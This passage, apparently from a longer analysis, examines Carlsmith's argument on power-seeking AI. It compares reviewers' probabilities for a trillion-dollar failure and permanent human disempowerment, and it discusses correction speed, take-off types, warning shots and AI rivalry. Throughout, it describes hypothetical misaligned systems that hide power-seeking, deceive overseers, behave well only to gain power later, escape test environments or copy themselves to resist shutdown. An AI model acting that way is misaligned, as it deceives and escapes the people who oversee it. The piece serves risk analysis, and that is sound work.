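Suppose the first three premises hold, and there is a 60% chance that correction is strong and a 40% chance that it is weak. If it is strong, a trillion-dollar failure happens 20% of the time, and 5% of those failures go on to disempower humanity. If it is weak, the figures are 90% and 80%. All of these numbers are invented. In 1,000 possible futures, they work out like this:

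| | Strong correction | Weak correction | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible futures | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| With a trillion-dollar failure | 120 | 360 | 480 |
| With disempowerment as well | 6 | 288 | 294 |

Of the 480 futures with a trillion-dollar failure, 294 end in disempowerment, so the fifth premise should get a probability of 61%. Correction is weak in three quarters of those 480 futures, compared with 40% of the original 1,000. Someone who forgot to update would still think correction was 60% likely to be strong, and would give the fifth premise only 35%. They would then put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure followed by disempowerment at 17% instead of 29%.

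If strong correction worked even better, so that only 2% of those futures had a trillion-dollar failure, the probability of the fourth premise would fall from 48% to 37%, but that of the fifth would rise from 61% to 78%. The chance that both happen would barely change, from 29.4% to 28.9%, because only 6 of the original 294 bad outcomes were in futures with strong correction. So someone who becomes more confident in early prevention may have to raise their estimate for the fifth premise, disempowerment, even though they think the world is slightly safer.

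Anonymous 1's answers fit this pattern. This reviewer gives a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and a 90% chance of disempowerment if one happens. A failure that got past the warning shots and feedback loops this reviewer is counting on would probably have little left to stop it. The example produces almost the same pair of answers if there is a 90% chance that correction is strong and lets only 1% of failures through, and if 98% of failures under weak correction end in disempowerment.

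Most of the other reviewers don't show this pattern. Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Lifland and Wallace all gave the fourth premise at least 80% and the fifth at least 50%, while Thorstad gave both low figures. This is consistent with the selection effect, which concerns how one person should revise their opinion of correction after a failure. Different people start with different opinions, and that can move both figures in the same direction. In the original example, raising the chance of strong correction from 60% to 90% lowers the answer for the fourth premise to 27% and for the fifth to 30%.

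Soares gives another reason for linking the two premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he argues that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He expects the usefulness of thinking to jump as its quality improves. A million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that fourteen-year-olds could finish in the same time, and AI might cross a gap like that in a weekend. Failures that did a trillion dollars of damage and went no further would then be rare, however good people were at correcting them.

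Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising the fifth premise to reflect a closer correlation with the fourth, which would mean raising his 40%. This may be part of why his overall estimate later rose above 10%.

### The fourth and fifth premises together

Confidence in early prevention can push the two answers in opposite directions, so their product is often a better guide to what a reviewer expects. This is the chance that, if the first three premises hold, misaligned systems both do a trillion dollars of damage and permanently disempower humanity.

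| Reviewer | Trillion-dollar failure | Disempowerment step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Anonymous 2 | Above 80% | Far below 1% | Below 1% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
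| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |

Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner differ by 70 percentage points on the fifth premise but by only four on the product of all the premises. They mostly disagree about when correction would work. Anonymous 1 expects correction to prevent a trillion-dollar failure, while Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about recovery after one.

The reviewers' median for the product is 20%, below Carlsmith's 26%, although their median for the fifth premise alone is 50%, above his 40%. I wouldn't put much weight on the reviewers' lower figure for the product, because it rises to 30% without Anonymous 2, who may have misread the questions. The reviewers' estimates also still vary widely. Thorstad and Kokotajlo differ nearly as much on the product as on the fifth premise alone, and no account of when correction works will reconcile their estimates.

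Garfinkel wrote on Open Philanthropy's form that he found the two premises hard to judge separately and would rather "skip premise 4" and estimate the product of their probabilities directly. He wasn't sure how to picture an APS system doing a trillion dollars of damage. It might be a financial crash, a pandemic that starts with a laboratory leak, a policy that slows economic growth or the collapse of a very valuable company. Some of these would require a much more frightening kind of misalignment than others, so the chance of disempowerment afterwards depends on which one happened.

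Carlsmith agreed that this was ambiguous and added a case that the fourth premise does not cover. AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, by running a successful economy of their own and expanding into space much faster than people did. Skipping the fourth premise would include such cases, but it would also hide the disagreement between Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner about when correction would work.

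### The multiple-stage fallacy

Forgetting to update, as in the 35% answer above, is one way to commit the multiple-stage fallacy. This is the alleged tendency to reach too low an estimate by multiplying the probabilities of many premises without properly conditioning each on the ones before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, named it. Soares's example is an estimate by the forecaster Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages.

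The fallacy can also come from a reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain by giving every premise about 50% will get an overall estimate of about 1.6% with six premises or 12.5% with three, whatever the premises are. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

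In the appendix with his three-premise check, Carlsmith also reverses both versions of the argument to consider how humanity might avoid catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises in the argument for catastrophe are true.

| Version | Probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises for catastrophe | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | About 5% catastrophe |
| Three premises for catastrophe | 65%, 35%, 20% | About 5% catastrophe |
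| Three ways to avoid it | 35%, 65%, 80% | About 95% safe |
| Six ways to avoid it | 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60%, 5% | About 95% safe |

Carlsmith's three-premise version gave about the same estimate as his six-premise version. If he had simply put each premise's probability near 50%, the three-premise estimate should have been about eight times as high. However, he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, so their agreement can't show that he was free of bias.

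The short version doesn't suggest that 40% was too low for disempowerment, either. It puts 20% on its last premise, which implies about 32% for disempowerment if Carlsmith's 65% for the trillion-dollar failure and 95% for the catastrophe are right. Some of the drop from 40% is legitimate, because the short version leaves out the premise about incentives.

Soares had reached 77% with three premises, and he suspected that Carlsmith's six would give him a lower number. He quickly assigned them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy himself. The second 95% is his answer for the disempowerment step, the same as Kokotajlo's.

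Kokotajlo blames the fallacy for part of the gap between the product of his six estimates, 44%, and his overall estimate of 65%. In a comment on the page where Carlsmith published the reviews, he wrote that his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the six numbers implied. Little of the gap can come from the disempowerment step, because raising his 95% for that step to 100% would only increase the product to 46%.

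Garfinkel's case is similar, and Carlsmith agreed with him that having so many premises might have lowered the result. Garfinkel had expected about 2%. To reach that by changing only the fifth premise, he would have to raise it from 30% to about 150%, which is impossible, so if his numbers are too low, the error must be spread over several premises. Carlsmith records that the survey Good Judgment later gave the superforecasters added a question on whether the product of their premise probabilities differed from a direct estimate.

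### When conditioning should change a view

Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some arguments do need many things to happen. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Merging those events into one premise would only hide how unlikely the combination is. He thought the AI argument had at least two separate parts, that advanced AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result, and that three premises was close to the minimum. In his view, the skill is in dividing an argument to reflect how the events are related.

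When several premises share a cause, he would make that cause its own premise. In Trump's case, one could first ask whether he was an unusually effective campaigner. In the example with 1,000 futures, one could first ask whether correction is strong, then estimate both later steps separately for each possibility. This gives the right 29%, and one doesn't have to remember the update. Nanda similarly wanted warning shots treated as a separate question.

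Soares thinks a common cause is likely even when nobody can name it. He argues that if the future could have gone in many directions but follows the first few stages of someone's argument, that person probably understood something, so the later stages should get more extreme probabilities. Carlsmith agreed. The possible common causes he could think of were a fast or concentrated take-off, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". But he saw no reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend much on when AI arrives or how well governments respond. He thought the most likely link between those premises was that the same people might turn out to be right about all of them.

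That kind of link can change the estimate a lot. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that Carlsmith's numbers are about right and a 10% chance that Soares's are. Soares's probabilities for the first four premises multiply to 73%, and Carlsmith's to 14%. If all four premises came true, the chance that Soares was right would rise from 10% to 37%, and the probability of the disempowerment step should be 61%. Averaging the two men's probabilities for that step with the original weights would give only 46%. Carlsmith's 40% may already allow for some of this, since he had talked to people with views like Soares's before he chose it.

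For Thorstad the effect could be very large, because his first four probabilities multiply to about 1 in 22,000. If he gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that Soares's numbers were right, he would have to raise his 0.5% for disempowerment to 89% once the first four premises came true. This calculation is a bit unfair to him because it considers only his view and Soares's. Someone can think that safe AI is very hard to build and also that people would nearly always win back control, and the first four premises coming true would support that view too. But to keep his estimate low, Thorstad's reason for finding permanent disempowerment implausible would have to still convince him after he had been badly wrong about the third premise.

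### Whether survival is the long shot

Soares didn't think the positive versions in Carlsmith's appendix helped. In them, humanity is safe if any one of several things goes well. Moderate uncertainty about each thing then makes survival look very likely, 7 in 8 with three things and 63 in 64 with six. Carlsmith answered that he had written them for a different purpose, to help readers who think it is a virtue to give any claim a low probability.

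Soares wanted an argument in which survival needs several things to go right. In his example, humanity might need three things to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers.

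Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that its result depends on whether survival needs all three. He thought it clearly might not, since an unprepared world could get lucky or a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem. If people had a 50% chance of surviving with at least one of the three missing, their overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to 61%.

The same choice of framing can change the estimate for the disempowerment step alone. Suppose that, after a trillion-dollar failure, AI systems must avoid shutdown, overcome human defences and then keep control for good. Giving each step a 70% chance makes disempowerment 34% likely. But if people must identify the cause, agree on a response and still be able to carry it out to prevent disempowerment, 70% for each of those steps makes disempowerment 66% likely. Each answer sounds moderate, but the two totals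 contradict each other, and someone who wrote only one list wouldn't notice. Soares recommends making both lists and reconciling them.

### Lifland's safe state

Lifland thinks forecasters should instead ask how likely the world is to reach a position like those that good players aim for in strategy board games, from which they are confident of winning. The final position would be a world in which aligned systems are in charge and there is almost no chance that anyone builds a misaligned system able to upset this. A temporary position might be a world where the main developers have agreed to slow down, safe and limited AI tools monitor for dangerous systems, and alignment research is moving quickly.

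He thinks Carlsmith's question leads people to imagine a particular system, or group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. They can then easily forget how many other actors could deploy such a system later. If humanity is never safe from the next careless developer, a very high probability of disempowerment may be justified, but people hesitate to give one because it sounds overconfident.

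Carlsmith objected that asking about a good future is too broad, because a forecaster would have to consider people misusing obedient AI, disappointing futures without a catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. But he accepted that his report could have put more emphasis on reaching a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland replied that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

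For the disempowerment step, this means that people may have to correct more than one trillion-dollar failure. Someone picturing a single disaster might give people a 90% chance of regaining control. If ten such disasters happened before the world reached a safe state, each with an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one ended in disempowerment would be about 65%. The real risk would change from one disaster to the next. It could fall, because the first disaster would give people a strong reason to change how they build and use AI, but it could also rise if later systems were more capable.

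## Whether correction could keep pace with AI progress

If people have to regain control several times before the world reaches a safe state, as Lifland fears, the speed of each correction matters, because developers will keep improving their systems in the meantime unless somebody stops them. By the time people are ready with a response that would have worked against the system that failed, a much more capable system may already be in use.

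### From the first sign to a lasting fix

To correct a failure, people have to detect it, trace it to an AI system's objectives, agree to act, shut the system down, and change whatever allowed the failure so that the next system doesn't repeat it. These steps can overlap, but rapid AI progress makes all of them harder.

Even after a failure that did a trillion dollars of damage, people could easily overlook other misaligned systems that hadn't done any yet. Carlsmith thinks a system with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment, because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. A disaster elsewhere could change that by weakening the people who would have stopped the system, so one failure might set off others just when investigators were busiest. Fast progress also makes investigators' experience go out of date, because they learn what suspicious behaviour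 looks like from one generation of systems, and the next generation is better at predicting what they will look for.

Finding the cause of the damage could take longer than noticing the damage. After a market crash, investigators would have to work out whether the AI system involved was misaligned, faulty, or obeying a criminal. Carlsmith expects rapid progress to bring general upheaval, which would give any strange event more possible explanations. Telling these causes apart matters less if Anonymous 2 is right that human misuse of AI might also prompt correction, since rules against misuse could restrain misaligned systems too.

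Agreement is probably the step AI tools can speed up least, because governments still have to trust one another. A company can recall a product quickly, as Carlsmith notes, but an international ban needs the consent of people who are profiting from the technology. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, imagines a team that knows its system is unsafe but decides that deploying it is the lesser danger, because a state already has a copy, has used it recklessly and will probably do something riskier next week. An agreement to stop might help everyone involved, but they have no time to negotiate one.

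Shutting down a system gets harder as it spreads and people come to depend on it. In his replies on Open Philanthropy's form, Carlsmith suspected Aschenbrenner of assuming that people would correct every grab for power short of world takeover, which Carlsmith himself didn't assume. He thought a system that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money there might join "the background set of many problems" that the world already has.

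A lasting fix has to work on systems that don't exist yet. Garfinkel, summarising the argument on Open Philanthropy's form, wrote that people might address the disasters they had already seen but do little to prevent new ones from the next generation of systems.

A hypothetical timetable shows how much speed could matter. It simplifies by treating capability as a single quantity, and it compares the best systems at the end of each step with the system that failed.

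| Step completed | Months since the failure | Capability, doubling every 12 months | Capability, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| Attribution | 6 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Agreement to act | 15 | 2.4 times | 13 times |
| Shutdown | 16 | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Lasting fix | 36 | 8 times | 512 times |

The lasting fix has to hold for systems eight times as capable as the one that failed if capability doubles at the slower rate, and 512 times as capable if it doubles at the faster rate. AI could also speed up the response. If it made every step three times as fast, the fix would have to hold for systems only eight times as capable, even with the faster doubling. But if agreement still took nine months and only the other steps became three times as fast, the fix would have to hold for systems about 23 times as capable.

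The table assumes that AI progress continues throughout. If people agreed early on to pause it, they could spend years on the lasting fix. Much of the disagreement about correction is therefore about whether a frightening failure would lead to such a pause.

### Five kinds of take-off

People who expect progress to be too fast for correction don't all expect the same thing. Carlsmith distinguishes five kinds of take-off:

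- **Fast take-off:** the move to much riskier AI takes little time.
- **Discontinuous take-off:** the move happens much faster than past trends would have led people to predict.
- **Concentrated take-off:** one actor or group ends up with far more powerful AI than anyone else. The actor could be a misaligned system.
- **Intelligence explosion:** AI helps to improve AI, and this feedback makes capabilities grow explosively for at least some time.
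- **Recursive self-improvement:** a particular system improves itself, then uses its better abilities to do so again and again.

Each can happen without some of the others. Progress could be fast but continuous if the existing trend was already steep, and many developers could advance together. It could also be fast without feedback, as in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "hardware overhang", where computers are already powerful enough for much better AI when somebody finds the right software. A system that improves itself need not cause an explosion, since each improvement might make the next one harder to find.

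Carlsmith thinks all five could make an important difference but none is necessary for disaster. AI could improve gradually, with many developers roughly level and nobody knowing how to align the most capable systems without a large alignment tax (the extra cost or lost capability that comes with building them safely). Cautious developers would accept the tax and fall behind, while less cautious ones kept deploying dangerous systems. Failures could then visibly get worse for years. People would have time to respond, but it wouldn't help unless they solved the technical problem or stopped the deployments.

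Carlsmith still thinks faster progress would make things worse. People would have less experience with failures before they faced the most dangerous systems, and less time to use what they had learned. A short lead would also give a developer a larger advantage. If capability doubled every year, a developer six months ahead would have systems about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's, but if it doubled every month, they would be 64 times as capable.

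Aschenbrenner put much more weight on speed in 2021. He thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI underwent a sudden intelligence explosion, which he called "foom", or many systems deceived people in the same way for years. If somebody in a garage could suddenly build an APS system in a world like today's, he wrote on Open Philanthropy's form, "we are doomed". Carlsmith thought the garage scenario was a straw man, but he found it plausible that a developer or a misaligned system with a realistic lead could turn that lead into a decisive strategic advantage at a range of take-off speeds.

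### Why people might respond in time

Aschenbrenner argues that society is far too cautious about new technology and will probably be cautious about AI too. He expects people to take extraordinary steps to shut AI systems down if they start to go wrong. His examples come mostly from the Covid-19 pandemic. Authorities suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over very rare side effects while a more contagious variant was spreading. No country ran human challenge trials in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, although he thinks these could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more. Governments held back even though a country that vaccinated its people early would have gained a huge advantage over its rivals. He says the usual arguments about competitive pressure on AI developers should have applied to vaccines too.

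The Johnson & Johnson vaccine case does show that correction can be fast. In April 2021, American regulators called for a pause in its use after a handful of cases of a rare clotting disorder, and they lifted the pause ten days later. They could move quickly because doctors were already reporting side effects to them and the manufacturer needed their permission to sell the vaccine. A developer whose AI needs no licence could carry on while governments argued about what had happened.

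Governments weren't uniformly cautious in the pandemic, either. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large trials had finished. That decision mainly endangered people who took the vaccine, whereas a single government that allowed a dangerous AI system could endanger everyone. Carlsmith agreed that people's caution about new technology was a helpful point, but he offered gain-of-function research as a counterexample. Researchers in this field give viruses new abilities to study them, sometimes making them more dangerous. Governments have permitted this research much more readily than Aschenbrenner's examples would suggest.

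Carlsmith adds some hopeful precedents. Accidents helped cause a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, though he thinks this reaction may well have done more harm than good. By 2021, nuclear weapons had spread to fewer countries and been used less than he would have predicted in 1950. People also gave up human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. He expects a serious AI failure to prompt similar reactions, including new safety standards and perhaps worldwide bans that would have seemed unthinkable before.

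The example of nuclear power is encouraging because people gave up something valuable after accidents that did far less damage than a war. But a country that stopped building reactors could burn coal or gas instead, and it was in no danger of being dominated by a neighbour with more reactors. A country that stopped developing AI might fear being dominated by one that continued. Reactors also take years to build, which gives public opinion time to affect how many get finished. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, since giving them up does weaken a country militarily, and several countries have never given them up.

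Anonymous 1's argument relies on this kind of feedback preventing a trillion-dollar failure, while Aschenbrenner expects people to recover even after one. He thinks AI systems could quite plausibly cause damage on the scale of climate change, but that people would very probably still stop them from taking over. He points out that when the Nazis threatened to take over the world, other countries organised to stop them.

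Carlsmith thinks some kinds of incompetence would help with correction. People are often suspicious of unfamiliar technology and overreact to small incidents, such as accidents with self-driving cars. He also expects long delays between developing an AI system and using it widely. Armed forces won't hand their nuclear weapons to the first advanced system they get, and even electricity took a long time to spread. These delays would give people more time to notice problems, even if nobody intended them as safety measures.

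### Why warnings might not be enough

Warning shots are central to the hopeful view. Weak systems are easier to stop and worse at anticipating when somebody will stop them, so people would probably see some of their failures before stronger systems fail. An early system might lie, try to escape from a test environment or access resources without permission. Researchers could also try to provoke such behaviour under safe conditions. Carlsmith hopes that warnings come early, when failures are easier to control and there is more time to respond, but he gives several reasons not to rely on them.

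People may see a problem without being able to solve it, or may solve only the part they can see. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Soares expects something like this. In his example, developers find that an AI is planning to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans no longer appear, despite warnings that this only hides the behaviour. Carlsmith thinks the heads of AI companies would react much more strongly than that to such an explicit plan, but he is less sure how they would respond to vaguer signs of bad intentions.

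Warnings may also become rarer as the danger grows. A more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power would fail, so it makes fewer of them. Developers might conclude that they had fixed the problem, or that earlier systems had misbehaved only because they weren't intelligent enough. In the worst case, systems might learn to hide their pursuit of power soon after they learned to seek it, even if AI as a whole was improving gradually. This is because understanding why power is useful may take much the same knowledge as understanding what happens to an AI that gets caught.

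Garfinkel is more hopeful about seeing bad behaviour during training. He argues on Open Philanthropy's form that a helpful personal assistant is very far from a system able to conquer the world, and that a training process crossing this gap by trial and error would produce many clumsy attempts at violence, manipulation or conquest. The people giving feedback would probably notice and penalise these attempts. But he is unsure how much this helps if a system can plan, because it might consider and reject the clumsy attempts internally, where nobody can see them.

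Carlsmith replied that he worries less about people rewarding openly bad behaviour than about them rewarding a system that behaves well only to gain power later, which would strengthen the scheming behind its good behaviour. He said he would feel a lot better if he knew this would never happen. Aschenbrenner thinks systems are unlikely to keep up such a deception through extensive testing and many years of use, and he expects that doing so would require very advanced long-range planning.

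Even if everyone recognised the danger, some developers might carry on for profit or military advantage, and their rivals would feel pressure to follow. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when he wrote his report more than thirty years later.

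Anonymous 1 considers this comparison misleading because far more people and companies can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. That is a good objection while only a few companies can afford to build them. Carlsmith expects the number to grow unless somebody prevents it, and that growth would make the comparison fairer. He also acknowledges that harm from AI could be much more immediate than harm from climate change and easier to blame on someone, which should make people quicker to act.

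Soares's preferred example is the pandemic, which Aschenbrenner also uses. In *Comments*, he calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about biological risks and predicts that the world won't respond by permanently ending gain-of-function research or by building the capacity to develop and distribute vaccines rapidly. He asks why people would stop AI, which will have enormous business interests behind it, if they can't stop research that has doubtful benefits and only a few academics behind it. Carlsmith found this argument fairly compelling.

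Aschenbrenner's and Soares's points about the pandemic are compatible. Aschenbrenner describes authorities refusing to allow something new, while Soares describes their failure to prepare for the next disaster. After a trillion-dollar AI failure, authorities would need both to withdraw the system responsible and to prevent developers from building another like it. They might do the first quickly and the second slowly. In the timetable above, they would shut the system down but never reach the lasting fix.

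Kokotajlo thinks much of the optimism about AI risk is based on, or goes along with, an expectation of warning shots, and that suitable ones could fail to occur for many reasons. He also expects a poor response. These views fit his 95% estimate for the disempowerment step.

### How wide the warning band is

Aschenbrenner imagines that people contain a particularly scary failure, then ban further systems of that kind and use narrower AI to work on alignment. Carlsmith objected on Open Philanthropy's form that the system would have to be frightening enough to bring about a global ban on a very profitable industry but too weak to disempower humanity. He thought this "might be a narrow band" of capability.

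Soares's doubt that trillion-dollar warnings would be common rests on the same argument. Carlsmith replied with an example in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, but kills 50 million people instead. People regain control only through an extreme effort, such as turning off the whole internet. Carlsmith could readily imagine that research bans and intense international coordination would follow, with countries threatening to bomb any rival that built a large enough computing cluster. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough to change people's minds, but thought events were unlikely to unfold in such a specific way.

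So they mostly agree about the response to the worst kind of warning shot and disagree about the chance of getting one. That chance depends on how sharply an AI's power increases with the quality of its thinking. Soares gives the example of an AI designing tiny machines that can kill people, where getting 90% of the way to a working design wouldn't give it 90% of the power. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time to extend their range to the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. An AI that could almost build the tiny machines might likewise do something impressive and alarming before it could take over.

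Carlsmith also finds it much harder to describe how a sudden takeover would happen without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking ability. A takeover that had to rely on persuasion, economic success or captured ordinary weapons would probably take longer and leave more evidence. Soares thinks the more exotic routes would easily be enough. Neither can point to a system that has crossed the band, so both are judging its width by analogy.

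The chance of a warning depends on both how fast capability grows and how wide the band is. Suppose capability has to double twice to get from the bottom of the band to the top. If it doubles every year, frontier systems spend two years inside the band. If people suffer an average of one very serious but containable failure a year, the chance of at least one in that time is about 86%. If capability doubles every month, frontier systems cross the band in two months and the chance falls to 15%. Slow progress doesn't guarantee a warning, especially if the band is narrow. If a quarter of a doubling were enough to cross it, the chance would be only 22% even with capability doubling once a year.

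This matters a great deal for the disempowerment step. Imagine that people stop 80% of the failures inside the band from ending in disempowerment, and none of those above it. The estimate then depends only on what share of trillion-dollar failures fall inside the band:

| Share inside the band | Chance of disempowerment | Reviewer with the same figure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | Aschenbrenner |
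| Three quarters | 40% | None (Carlsmith's own figure) |
| One quarter | 80% | Lifland |
| One sixteenth | 95% | Kokotajlo |

These people didn't reach their numbers this way, and they also disagree about how well people would respond. But the calculation shows that someone could share Aschenbrenner's confidence in human institutions and still end up with Kokotajlo's 95% by expecting the band to be narrow. The narrow-band argument assumes only that a small improvement in capability makes a large difference to what an AI can do, so it could hold even if progress were slow in calendar time.

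### What the reviewers argued later

In 2021, Aschenbrenner treated an intelligence explosion as one of two exceptions to his optimism, but by 2024 he thought one was likely. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published that year, he argued that AI systems could soon automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

The essays don't return to Carlsmith's premises, so any new figure in place of Aschenbrenner's 20% would be an inference rather than his own estimate. Still, his original reasoning suggests that his estimate should rise. Suppose someone gives disempowerment a 10% chance without an intelligence explosion and a 60% chance with one. If they think an explosion has a 20% chance, their overall estimate is 20%. Raising that chance to 80% raises the estimate to 50%. The increase would be smaller if they had also become more hopeful about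 alignment or governments' responses.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had both given high estimates, later described in detail how correction might fail. Their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, written with three co-authors, follows AI development to an intelligence explosion. In one ending AI systems kill everyone, and in the other developers slow down in time. The essay *Contra Collier on IABIED* calls the scenario an extrapolation of predictable trends, which makes it an example of progress that is continuous and still too fast for people to control.

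The people in *AI 2027* get many chances to notice the danger, but competition makes it harder for them to act. A scenario like this is useful for checking whether a story holds together, but it can't show how probable the story is. Someone who expected governments to act quickly would probably write a different one.

Soares argued publicly that the risk was very high. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an immediate worldwide halt to large-scale AI development. Clara Collier, reviewing it in *Asterisk Magazine*, objected that the book relied on an intelligence explosion without explaining why one was likely. *Contra Collier* replies that the book's main story deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost power. On that reading, Soares had moved closer to Carlsmith's position that disaster doesn't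 require any particular kind of take-off, though he remained far more pessimistic.

Collier also disputed the book's claim that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. She argued that people will have more than one attempt if progress is continuous. *Contra Collier* compares the situation to discovering an asteroid too late to try deflecting it twice. Earlier space missions would be useful preparation, but a failed deflection would still kill everyone. Similarly, people might learn something from a weak AI's failed takeover attempt without gaining experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

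The two sides are partly counting different things, since people may get many chances to learn from systems that can't take over but none after a permanent takeover. The more important question is whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. *Contra Collier* gives one reason they might not. An AI that can't take over has little reason to think about how to do it, so the first system able to succeed might also be the first to scheme seriously. But the essay calls this a hard question and accepts that studying weaker systems over a long, slow period would help.

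Carlsmith had taken a more hopeful view in his exchange with Soares. He expected people to spend years working with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to provide relevant evidence, with AI tools giving them increasingly useful help. He thought the image of a single "big red deploy button" was misleading, because people would try systems in limited settings and withdraw them when they saw problems. Soares thought that by the time AI could contribute much to AI research, the final period of danger would already have begun. Whether it lasted three months or three years mattered less to him than how well prepared people were when it started.

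People could also get many chances and miss them all, explaining away each failure as a peculiarity of the system that caused it. *Contra Collier* says developers are already seeing a steady trickle of warning signs, but that these aren't blatant enough to make most developers change course. Slower progress should help a great deal if the lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Otherwise, it helps only if people use the extra time to stop building stronger systems.

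## Whether rivalry among AIs would protect humans

If many AI systems have comparable power, one that tries to seize control threatens the others' plans too, and they may help people stop it. Aschenbrenner gives this as his first reason for thinking misaligned AI would be easier to correct than Carlsmith expects. Carlsmith replied at length and came to think that much of their disagreement depended on this point.

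### Countries and companies as a precedent

On Open Philanthropy's form, Aschenbrenner describes human society as a collection of "depraved agents" that keep one another in check by competing. One of his examples is China, which he describes as an agent with very bad aims, the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and which he says is probably trying to gain power. He is quite worried about China, but he thinks competition is generally very good at restraining such agents. His milder example is Amazon, which has a great deal of power and aims that differ from humanity's, but which he thinks society still manages to direct, more or less, towards things people want.

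Aschenbrenner acknowledges that an AI might be much smarter than any country or company, but he thinks this objection usually assumes a unipolar world. He expects the first APS systems to arrive in a world already full of human-level language models and very capable narrow AIs, which would give the people opposing a rogue system plenty of "firepower". He also thinks APS systems will arrive well after other powerful AI, so people will have more experience and better tools by then.

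Carlsmith accepts some of this. He writes that an AI system's attempt to gain power can fail because the opposition is strong, however capable the system is, and that people will probably be much better at detecting and resisting dangerous AI than they were in 2021. He adds that a system could far outperform the best individual workers and still lose to a large organisation with good technology.

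But China and Amazon consist of people, which weakens the comparison. Carlsmith notes that corporations can do much more than individuals, but that human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them in important ways. Amazon's employees can resign, strike or talk to journalists, and its managers also need breathable air. A company made up entirely of AI systems wouldn't have these constraints. The record of restraint among countries and companies that depend on people may therefore not carry over to rivals that don't.

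### Chimpanzees and click-maximisers

Carlsmith's main reply is that humans could lose power even if no AI ever took over the world. He worries that misaligned systems in general will become much more capable than humans, even when humans use the tools they can control and cooperate as much as they realistically can. The systems could then gain power at humans' expense while still competing with one another.

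Carlsmith argues that AIs could restrain one another without protecting humans, just as people constantly restrain one another without helping chimpanzees. In his AI example, many very powerful APS systems, none of them conscious, each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They are evenly enough matched to hold one another back, but humans and human institutions can't compete with any of them. He expects that humans would be disempowered and the world would come to revolve around clicks.

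The same thing has happened among humans. The European powers were bitter rivals in the late nineteenth century, but they divided most of Africa among themselves. By 1914, only Ethiopia and Liberia were still widely counted as independent. But Ethiopia's case also supports Aschenbrenner's view. Ethiopia bought modern weapons from competing European suppliers and used them to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. Rivalry among stronger powers helped Ethiopia because it could use that rivalry to build its own military strength.

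Aschenbrenner therefore also has to show that if the world contains many advanced AI systems, humans, with the tools they control, will stay competitive with those systems. Carlsmith thought their main disagreement was about how strong this inference is.

The chimpanzee analogy shows that rivalry among the strong doesn't necessarily protect the weak, but it leaves open whether humans would become the weak party. Carlsmith calls the argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring dominance. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will have a lot of control over how they build and empower AI systems. And humans would start out owning the factories, land and computers.

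### Two ways to stay competitive

Carlsmith sees two ways that humans could keep up:

- **Aligned competitors.** People learn to build aligned APS systems that can hold their own against the misaligned ones.
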